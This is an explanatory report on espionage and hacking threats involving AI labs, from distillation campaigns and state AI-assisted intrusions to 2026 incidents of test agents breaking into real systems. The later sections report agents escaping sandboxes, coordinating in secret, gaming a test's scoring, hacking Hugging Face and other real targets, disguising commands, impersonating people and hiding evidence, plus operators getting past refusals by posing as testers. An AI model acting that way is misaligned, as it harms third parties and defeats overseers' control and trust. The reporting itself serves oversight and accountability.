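*The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

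The standard defences for weights are to keep few copies, require a second person to approve access and limit how fast data can leave. If a company capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, stealing two terabytes would take more than 18 days, giving security staff time to notice. The cap would barely protect a forum post about a training method, because a hacker could copy it in a moment.

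The research organisation RAND proposed five security levels in a 2024 study of how to secure model weights. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough budget for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A skilled individual looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | $1 million |
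| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

Clayton's warning about state-sponsored espionage concerns the last two rows. RAND judged in 2024 that protection against the most capable states would take years of work and require help from national security agencies.

Its study did not grade individual labs, so the clearest evidence of their security comes from the companies. When Anthropic adopted stricter security for its models in May 2025, it said the new standard was not designed to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company, which puts the standard at roughly level 3. That statement is well over a year old and covers one company, which may have improved its defences since. Even so, a typical lab was unlikely to have been ready for a determined foreign state at that time.

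### Distillation through ordinary customer access

In distillation, someone sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, saves its answers and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it with a competitor's model requires no break-in, but it usually violates that company's terms of use. The student gets only part of the teacher's ability, but its developer may save a lot of time and money.

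The most valuable answers include the reasoning that the teacher model writes out before its final answer. Training on this reasoning can give the student model methods that carry over to new questions, while training on final answers alone teaches it only what to say about particular questions.

Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this restriction. It said the labs used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of other customers. In September, Anthropic accused seven labs, including the original three, and most of the figures it gave for individual labs were much larger than those in February.

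| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

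The seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and Anthropic gave no total for it.

In its own 2025 research, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its R1 model to make much smaller models far better at reasoning. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of that number, while Alibaba's 151 million are almost 190 times the 800,000. Not every exchange makes useful training data, but a campaign of Alibaba's size could plausibly improve a model substantially.

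The Alibaba campaign also seems to have sped up. Anthropic had earlier told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to the legal and security site Lawfare. If both counts are right, at least 122 million more followed in the next eight weeks. That would be more than two million a day, up from about 640,000. Some of the increase may come from Anthropic getting better at recognising Alibaba's accounts.

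Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports the chip export controls that it says distillation undermines, so it is not a neutral source. But it has explained that it identified them by comparing internet addresses and data attached to the requests, matching some accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases checking its findings with other companies that had seen the same activity. None of the three labs accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

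The US government has since made similar accusations in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA (the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity) and the FBI (2026) on Chinese distillation campaigns. The agencies named five of the seven companies that Anthropic had named, plus StepFun. They wrote that these companies had been distilling models from several American labs since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

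Parts of this joint advisory are less convincing than its general finding. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the first release of R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but the dates as written cannot be right. The claim about a core strategy is also hard to test, because the agencies infer it mainly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns and do not measure how good the Chinese models would have been without the campaigns.

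The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. That doesn't mean it ordered them, so the evidence fits commercial espionage better than state-sponsored espionage. Beijing has still taken a side, warning of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

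Some of the campaigns sent sensitive data from the distillers' own customers to Anthropic, the American company whose model they were copying. Anthropic reported that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance footage of a single person from a network that included cameras outside military sites. DeepSeek similarly passed on working login details for a Russian government database.

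To defend themselves, labs look for groups of accounts that send huge numbers of similar requests, ban them, and ask suspicious customers to prove who they are. Claude now also summarises its reasoning before it responds, which makes transcripts less useful for training. The agencies recommend subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers to make them less useful, but an honest customer flagged by mistake could then get worse answers without knowing it.

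These defences have some effect. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model, after safeguards spoiled its results. But its employees moved to an older Claude model and to another American lab's best model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. One lab's protection therefore depends partly on what its competitors do. Similarly, when Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

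Purchased transcripts are even harder to stop. The original conversation may come from a real customer with an ordinary question, so the lab sees nothing unusual. A reseller saves the exchange and later sells it where the lab can't see the sale. Martindale reported in September that this route remained difficult to close, even where direct campaigns might be simple to block.

### Surveillance and harassment of staff

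Following employees or eavesdropping on them can reveal what they are working on, whom they meet and what could be used to pressure them. Constantin reported that prosecutors have charged a Russian with stalking staff at Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. A stalking charge does not require proof that the suspect worked for a government, so the charge alone does not establish state espionage.

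The Russian campaign against drone makers is better evidence of a state's interest in particular people. The hackers broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used the connection to try to install spyware on guests' phones and computers. Anthropic found that they combined hotel records with data from the devices to choose whom to pursue next. They were especially interested in people connected with Ukraine, including drone manufacturers. An engineer could still have lost secrets in a hotel room even if their employer had excellent office security.

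Labs have started to separate people and conversations inside their buildings. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and keeps private meeting rooms apart from those open to visitors. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Constantin took these details from the *Financial Times*, which relied on people familiar with the companies' plans.

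Restricting access to rooms makes it harder to plant a listening device, if companies enforce the rules. OpenAI's rules already barred Alfozan from the conference room he allegedly bugged. Companies have little control over what happens to staff in hotels, on the street or at home, but they can supply clean devices for travel and tell staff whom to call if someone follows them.

### The dispute over foreign-born staff

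Ding and Alfozan are both foreign nationals, and some conservatives have generalized from such cases. On 15 October, two days after the court unsealed the complaint against Alfozan, the website Hot Air published *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026). The headline extends suspicion of one man to foreign workers at US AI firms in general.

A serious argument for extra screening is that governments can more easily pressure people whose parents or children live under their control. A 2017 Chinese law also requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Even a loyal employee may find a threat to relatives hard to resist. Screening for this kind of pressure could protect the employee as well as the lab.

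But American labs depend heavily on researchers from abroad. Using papers from a major 2022 conference, the think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. If a policy meant to keep knowledge in the country drove many of the Chinese researchers away, American labs would lose much of their talent, and some of those researchers would take what they knew to Chinese competitors.

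Anthropic has warned investors in its filing that restrictions on the movement of technical talent could make it harder to recruit and keep qualified people, according to Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. Between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years, the government approved 219 of its workers for H-1B visas, which let employers hire foreign specialists temporarily. That figure understates how many foreign-born people work there because it leaves out permanent residents, naturalised citizens and people on other visas.

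The company also said that officials might target its employees' visas because of its positions on AI regulation. If a government could use security checks to punish a company for its views, labs would have a reason to resist checks that might otherwise help them.

The administration's supporters disagree about H-1B visas. Trump has called H-1B "a great program", and technology companies defend it, while immigration hardliners want tighter limits. A federal judge blocked a $100,000 fee on some applications, and the administration has since proposed one of $103,265. It also wants to end the 60-day period visa holders have to find a new job after losing one. A fee would not identify spies, and a foreign intelligence service could afford it more easily than a start-up could.

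Nationality is also a poor guide to who will steal secrets. Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years, was born in Chicago. American law generally forbids employers from rejecting applicants because of their national origin, so labs could not lawfully adopt a blanket ban on that basis.

In the recent cases, people's conduct was more revealing than their nationality. Ding copied files in bulk while preparing to run another company, and Alfozan allegedly searched for rooms where executives met. Checks on everyone with access to model weights or important research, regardless of nationality, would cover both men as well as an American who wanted to sell secrets. The checks would still have to include questions about foreign relatives and business interests, which would fall more heavily on immigrants. But a lab could apply them without driving away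 most of the researchers it needs.

### What the government offers companies

The White House has committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web. This intelligence could include information the companies cannot get themselves, such as who controls the suspicious accounts they see on their systems or what a foreign government has asked for.

Secrecy limits what the agencies can tell AI labs. An agency may be unable to explain a warning without revealing its source, and many lab employees are not cleared to read classified reports. Former intelligence officers on the staff may know what to ask for and whom to call, but they cannot share classified details with colleagues who lack clearance.

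The September advisory avoided that problem because anyone could read it. NSA, CISA and FBI described the warning signs of distillation, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and urged model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see. A campaign spread across several companies may look small to each of them but be obvious in their combined records.

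The FBI offers companies briefings on foreign spying and a place to report it. It can also obtain search warrants and make arrests, which a corporate security team cannot do. Google cooperated with the investigation of Ding, and the FBI arrested Alfozan nine days after OpenAI's staff found the recorder.

Companies generally decide for themselves whether to ask the FBI for help. A lab may hold back because it fears bad publicity, a fall in its share price or agents going through its files. It may also misjudge who is behind an intrusion, so it has reason to call the FBI before ruling out a foreign state. In 2023, OpenAI's executives decided for themselves that no foreign state was behind an intrusion at the company.

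## How AI adds to foreign hacking and spying

"AI espionage" can mean spying on AI companies or using AI to spy on anyone. Clayton was talking about the second when he said on CNBC that AI amplifies existing risks to digital infrastructure.

Foreign hackers had broken into critical infrastructure before AI could help them much. In February 2024, American agencies warned that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. Clayton's claim therefore depends on whether AI lets such groups work faster, attack more targets or use fewer people.

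### Which parts of a break-in AI speeds up

Hackers choose a target, study its systems for weaknesses, get in, collect passwords that open other systems, then find valuable files and copy them. Much of this work is reading and trial and error, which an AI agent can do for many targets at once.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives examples of how much time AI saved human operators. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and getting in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

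Hackers most often use AI to write malicious software. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that, of 832 accounts that misused Claude, 67.3 per cent were used for this and 6.5 per cent for help moving through a network the hacker had already entered. Few intruders get that far, so the second figure may understate how useful AI is to those who do. The data also leave out hackers who avoid Anthropic's models because the company watches for misuse.

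People still choose the targets, decide when to attack and judge which stolen material matters. They also have to check the AI's work.

### The campaign Anthropic reported in 2025

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

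The operators got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. But Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to verify its results.

Outside experts doubted how much AI added to the hacking. Ars Technica reported in November 2025 that the security researcher Dan Tentler questioned why attackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else. Others pointed to the low success rate and the use of ordinary, freely available hacking tools. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening people to win regulation that would hurt its open-source competitors.

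Anthropic also did not publish technical traces that other companies could look for in their own networks, or explain why it blamed the Chinese state. It did publish such traces for several cases in September 2026.

The 80 to 90 per cent figure is good evidence that AI saved a great deal of labour, but it does not mean that Claude could have run the campaign alone. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so it could have missed work the hackers did elsewhere. Choosing a target may also take a few minutes and matter more than hours of scanning.

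### The warnings of 2026

In June 2026 an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models were months away from being able to launch major cyberattacks and overwhelm government and business defences (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*).

On 27 August, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, a letter from industry, predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. It listed hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure behind the internet as at risk. More than 100 organisations had signed by that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026), and the number later passed 150.

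Many of the signatories sell AI models or security software, so they would profit if customers acted on the warning. The letter contains no figures for how much attacks would increase. Still, banks and insurers also signed it, and they would bear some of the losses from attacks.

A tool called Artex soon provided better evidence. A Chinese engineer, Li Puhua, released it in August for testing a network's defences, and hackers adapted it for attacks. Artex has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one and state a goal in words. Its agents then carry out the steps.

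The FBI said in a 13 November alert about Artex that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access, meaning control over important parts of a system, in under three hours. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. This figure counts installations rather than attacks, and some of the installations may belong to legitimate testers.

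JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reproduces the alert, reports that attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. It also reports that a compromise of the software company ConnectWise led to attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

Li removed the original code in October and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, but copies still circulate. Most of the attackers' installations that investigators analysed ran Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, which were cheap and did not visibly refuse requests presented as security testing. Holding American developers responsible would do little to stop attacks that use Chinese models.

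### China

Hackers used Artex against Clayton's office, according to people who spoke to *The New York Times*. They entered an unclassified system that analyses public and commercial information and is shared by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA and at least one other spy agency. *US spy agencies hacked as Jay Clayton becomes acting cyber director* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an official in Clayton's office said the breach had not disrupted any critical capabilities.

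In November, investigators did not know who was responsible for the breach. By early December, officials thought hackers tied to China were most likely behind it, and some officials and experts also linked them to breaches of the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department. Officials said AI had probably let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). The use of Artex, a Chinese-made tool, is weak evidence of Chinese responsibility because anyone can download it.

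Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) gives firmer evidence about particular groups. It names six that have used Artex to speed up their existing work, including China's Salt Typhoon, which broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies in 2024. Those break-ins happened before Artex existed, so in this case AI has clearly added to a known danger.

Anthropic also found Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, using Claude against about 50 organisations. One of their automated projects found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month. Two of the operators were undergraduates, so the case is weaker evidence about the Chinese state, although the group collected material that matched the state's intelligence priorities. It is stronger evidence that a small team can now attempt operations that used to require a large one.

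### Russia

The campaign that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard targeted government bodies as well as drone makers. The hackers scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government's technology authority.

AI also made the group harder to stop. When security companies learn to recognise a piece of malicious software, its owners must normally spend time and money replacing it. This group used AI agents to check whether its software was being detected and to rebuild it automatically. The people in the group mainly adjusted the instructions when the process needed refining.

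### Iran

There is less public evidence on Iran, and it is older. In November 2023, hackers linked to the Revolutionary Guards took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Controllers of that type often still had their factory passwords. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that the same group had asked ChatGPT about industrial equipment but had gained little that it could not have found without AI.

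The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) mentions more recent cases tied to Iran. Anthropic's report covers surveillance, propaganda and weapons as well as hacking, so the mention alone does not show that Iran has become better at hacking. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so OpenAI's old finding offers little reassurance now.

### North Korea

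North Korean groups have made AI part of their daily work. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) ranks them on a four-stage scale, with three groups at the top. One of the three is Jade Sleet, which the FBI calls TraderTraitor. Over five days in June it posed as a recruiter for an AI company, then did the same with two more fake companies.

Another group, Onyx Sleet, produced more than 100 files designed to trick particular recipients, often making dozens within minutes. Microsoft still judged that people directed the operations, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026).

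### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026) reported that they took it within minutes. Two days later, the FBI blamed TraderTraitor.

After an investigation, Binance described months of preparation for the theft, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The company had earlier pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop, according to *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe, 2026). It said it had replaced about 95 per cent of the affected funds with its own money.

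Only the hijacking of the AI tool looks new in Binance's account. TraderTraitor's usual way of breaking in works without AI. A fake recruiter sends the target a coding test or an app containing malicious software, according to *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance* (Stone, 2026).

TraderTraitor had already stolen about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025 without hijacking an AI tool. It did so by compromising the computer of a developer at a company that supplied Bybit's wallet software. The Binance theft was larger, but the difference does not show how much AI contributed, because the amount stolen also depended on how much money the hackers could reach.

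AI may still have helped the thieves prepare, since Microsoft had caught the same group using AI to pose as recruiters four months earlier. The thieves then moved the money through thousands of apparently automated transactions (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), but ordinary software can do that without AI.

Clayton's word "amplifies" describes the fake interviews better than the hijacked tool, because a company that gives an AI tool access to its systems creates another way in for attackers, even those who have no AI themselves.

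### Water, power, communications and defence

The evidence differs between the kinds of infrastructure that Clayton's warning covers.

| System | Earlier foreign attack | Evidence that AI adds to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Hackers linked to Iran took over a controller in Pennsylvania in 2023 | Thin. The FBI's list of sectors attacked with Artex does not include water |
| Power | Volt Typhoon entered energy companies' networks | The FBI lists energy among the sectors attacked with Artex |
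| Communications | Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine US companies in 2024 | Salt Typhoon now uses Artex |
| Defence | Chinese hackers stole American military aircraft designs | Hackers reportedly used Artex to enter the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command, and a Russian group used Claude to steal drone technology |

The claim is strongest for communications and defence. Most of the recent cases also involve stolen data. Cutting off water or electricity usually requires control of the machinery and some knowledge of how the particular plant works, and stealing emails is not evidence that hackers have either. Clayton nevertheless expects more disruption. Stanciuc reported that Clayton said of outages in November, "we're going to see more".

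### What hardening involves

Hardening a system means giving attackers fewer ways in and limiting what they can do once inside. A water company might replace default passwords, install security updates, require a second proof of identity at login and take its pump controls off the public internet. It can also separate those controls from its office network, keep backups and practise running the plant by hand.

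These measures work against AI-assisted attacks too. Artex typically tries known flaws that owners have not fixed, so an updated system gives it less to exploit. But some equipment cannot be updated without interrupting an essential service. The August letter recommends adding other protections around such equipment and testing that they work.

The government's powers over cybersecurity vary by industry. Large parts of the electricity system have had mandatory cybersecurity standards for well over a decade. For water, the Environmental Protection Agency told states in March 2023 to check cybersecurity during their inspections, then withdrew the instruction that October after several states and water associations sued. In 2024 the agency said that more than 70 per cent of the water systems it had recently inspected were violating basic requirements to plan for risks and emergencies.

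CISA, the federal civilian cybersecurity agency, offers utilities free scans for weaknesses and sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix flaws that hackers are exploiting. It lost about a third of its staff in 2025, which makes it harder to help thousands of small utilities.

In November the White House also made Clayton acting national cyber director while its nominee, Kirsten Davies, awaits Senate confirmation. The job gives him a direct role in coordinating federal cyber policy, but he still cannot order a water company to replace its equipment.

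### How far defenders gain

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do, write fixes and search records for signs of a break-in. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested the first two in a competition that ended in August 2025. The finalists' systems found 54 planted software flaws, 86 per cent of the total, and fixed 43. The average cost was about $152 per task.

Automated attacks can also be easier to notice. Constantin quoted Joe Lin, who runs the offensive cyber company Twenty, as saying of Artex, "You're trading off on stealth." The FBI also found that the tool makes enough attempts to set off alarms, though it moves so fast that defenders struggle to respond. Alarms are therefore most useful to organisations that have staff on duty at night or software that can block intruders automatically.

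Large technology companies and banks can afford both, and they can often get the best models. A small water company may have nobody whose main job is security. The letter asks governments and AI labs to give such organisations money, models and hands-on help. The hands-on help may matter most, because although a model can find a flaw in minutes, someone who knows the plant still has to install the fix without interrupting the water supply.

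## Break-ins by AI agents that nobody ordered

The hackers who used Artex or Claude against foreign targets chose their victims, but in 2026 AI agents also broke into computers that nobody had told them to enter. These break-ins prompted Clayton's remark about AI products that hack websites. Most of the known cases happened while a developer or an outside tester was measuring how well a model could hack. The agents had been told to attack a practice target and went on to attack real ones.

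### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into it during an internal test of hacking skill. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. The prototype's agents led the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

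In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the hack worked. OpenAI had set the agents up to work alone and without internet access, but they got online and found a way to leave one another messages. Three researchers investigated: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

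The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and login details for the company's messaging platform. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Agents also got into an application that a customer ran on Modal, another cloud platform, and used exposed logins to enter four accounts on four other services. By 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data.

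Impossible tasks seem to have triggered the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But a published paper about the test described another check on how an agent had found its flag, so the agents kept looking for a way to fool the scoring system.

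OpenAI said in July that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. METR concluded in August that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Either way, the attack was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the additional check.

Some agents refused to take part. One wrote in its reasoning that the hacking was "clearly unethical. We won't." Another recognised that Hugging Face was outside its assignment and paused, but carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board. OpenAI concluded that its agents were not careful enough about whose instructions they accepted. It also found that training had rewarded similar cheating, which may have made the prototype more likely to cheat in the test.

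Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its security team stopped the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July. On 19 July, an alert at OpenAI flagged activity in its internal systems. OpenAI staff linked this activity to the break-in the next day and told Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July, soon after learning of it, but its agents had been using other people's Hugging Face logins since 10 July.

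OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and security staff closed some of the gaps. But the leaders handling that problem did not know about the message board, and the hacking tests resumed. Agents were back online by 8 July.

After the incident, OpenAI locked away the prototype's weights and paused one stage of training for its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now stop the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

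METR's account is valuable because OpenAI did not write it, but the investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR said it removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

The records were not fully reliable either. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran. All the examples were minor, but they matter for accountability because such transcripts are the main evidence of what an agent did.

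### Claude in Anthropic's own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, Fortune (2026) reported, and on 30 July it announced three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In August it found a fourth, which dated from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but it did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests.

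The victims were real organisations, and some of them lost data:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
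- **An internal research model** broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it worked out that they were real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September the company said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote. It now thought the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly pursued their tasks.

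An experiment with Mythos 5 supports the revised explanation. Researchers restarted the model from points partway through the incident and gave it clearer signs that the internet was real. It acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Clear limits in the original instructions might therefore have prevented some of the damage, but none of the four sets of instructions listed which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

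Newer models behaved better when Anthropic recreated the PyPI incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30 per cent. The newer models misbehaved only after stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better against a target they recognised as real. They are probably safer, but a simulation cannot show how much safer.

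Unlike OpenAI's agents, each Claude agent worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence.

### Claude Mythos 5 in the UK test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise that tested seven models on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

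In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. Mythos 5 also sent harmful files to real people. One agent left notes on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used.

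AISI found no resulting harm, but it warned that in several cases only human vigilance had kept the model from succeeding. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. AISI told GitHub, contacted others affected, and published its findings on 4 August. AISI, not Anthropic, discovered and announced what the model had done. Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

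AISI attributed the behaviour partly to the model's persistence on a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made it seem that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole cause, because the agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it had not been clear to the institute that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction.

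In August, AISI could not tell to what extent the agent had believed its victims were characters in a test, and the results of its analysis up to then were mixed. In September, Anthropic said it planned to assess the records of the UK test as well.

### Visa forms and other cases from October

According to Stan, the Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. This required no hacking skill, because Claude agents sent the 20 applications for nonimmigrant (temporary) visas through the State Department's public website. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that one was sent in May and 19 in August, and that the department had not processed any when the problem came to light.

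Cross (2026) reported in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the agents submitted incomplete visa applications on the real website after practice environments failed to load. The agents were presumably supposed to fill in a mock form.

Agents also tried to get into a range of government websites and sent Philadelphia's police a fake homicide tip, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026). Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) attributes the tip to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models, so less capable agents can evidently cause trouble too. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and left the name and contact fields blank.

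Filling in a public form is not a break-in, and Anthropic rated these incidents as less severe than the earlier ones. That seems fair for the visa forms, but a false tip could do more harm by wasting detectives' time or directing them towards an innocent person. The same disclosure included conduct much closer to hacking, such as agents exploiting basic software flaws to run commands.

Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and restricted some internet access during testing. The Force's leaders then told all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". They also called disclosure "not optional", although whether the law requires it is a separate question.

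In another case that became public in October, agents read confidential records at Indian companies during testing. Such access can harm a company even if the agents don't damage or change anything, because the company can no longer be sure who has seen its records.

### What the developers controlled

| Incident | Internet access | Who noticed first | Time from first known act to public report |
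|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Blocked, but agents got online | Hugging Face | 11 days |
| Claude in Anthropic's hacking tests | Left open by mistake | Anthropic, from old records | Up to about 8 months |
| Mythos 5 in the UK test | Given deliberately by AISI | AISI | 10 days |
| Claude's visa applications | Available during testing | Anthropic | About 5 months |

**Internet access.** Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the accidental internet connection in Anthropic's tests with the deliberate one in AISI's. The accident is not necessarily easier to excuse, because Anthropic was running hacking tests without knowing that they were connected to other people's computers. AISI knew that its agents were online and wanted them to be able to download tools, although it admits that it failed to reconsider the risk quickly enough as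 models improved. OpenAI has the strongest defence on this point, since it had tried to keep its agents offline and they used previously unknown software flaws to get out. That defence is weaker after late May, when OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet.

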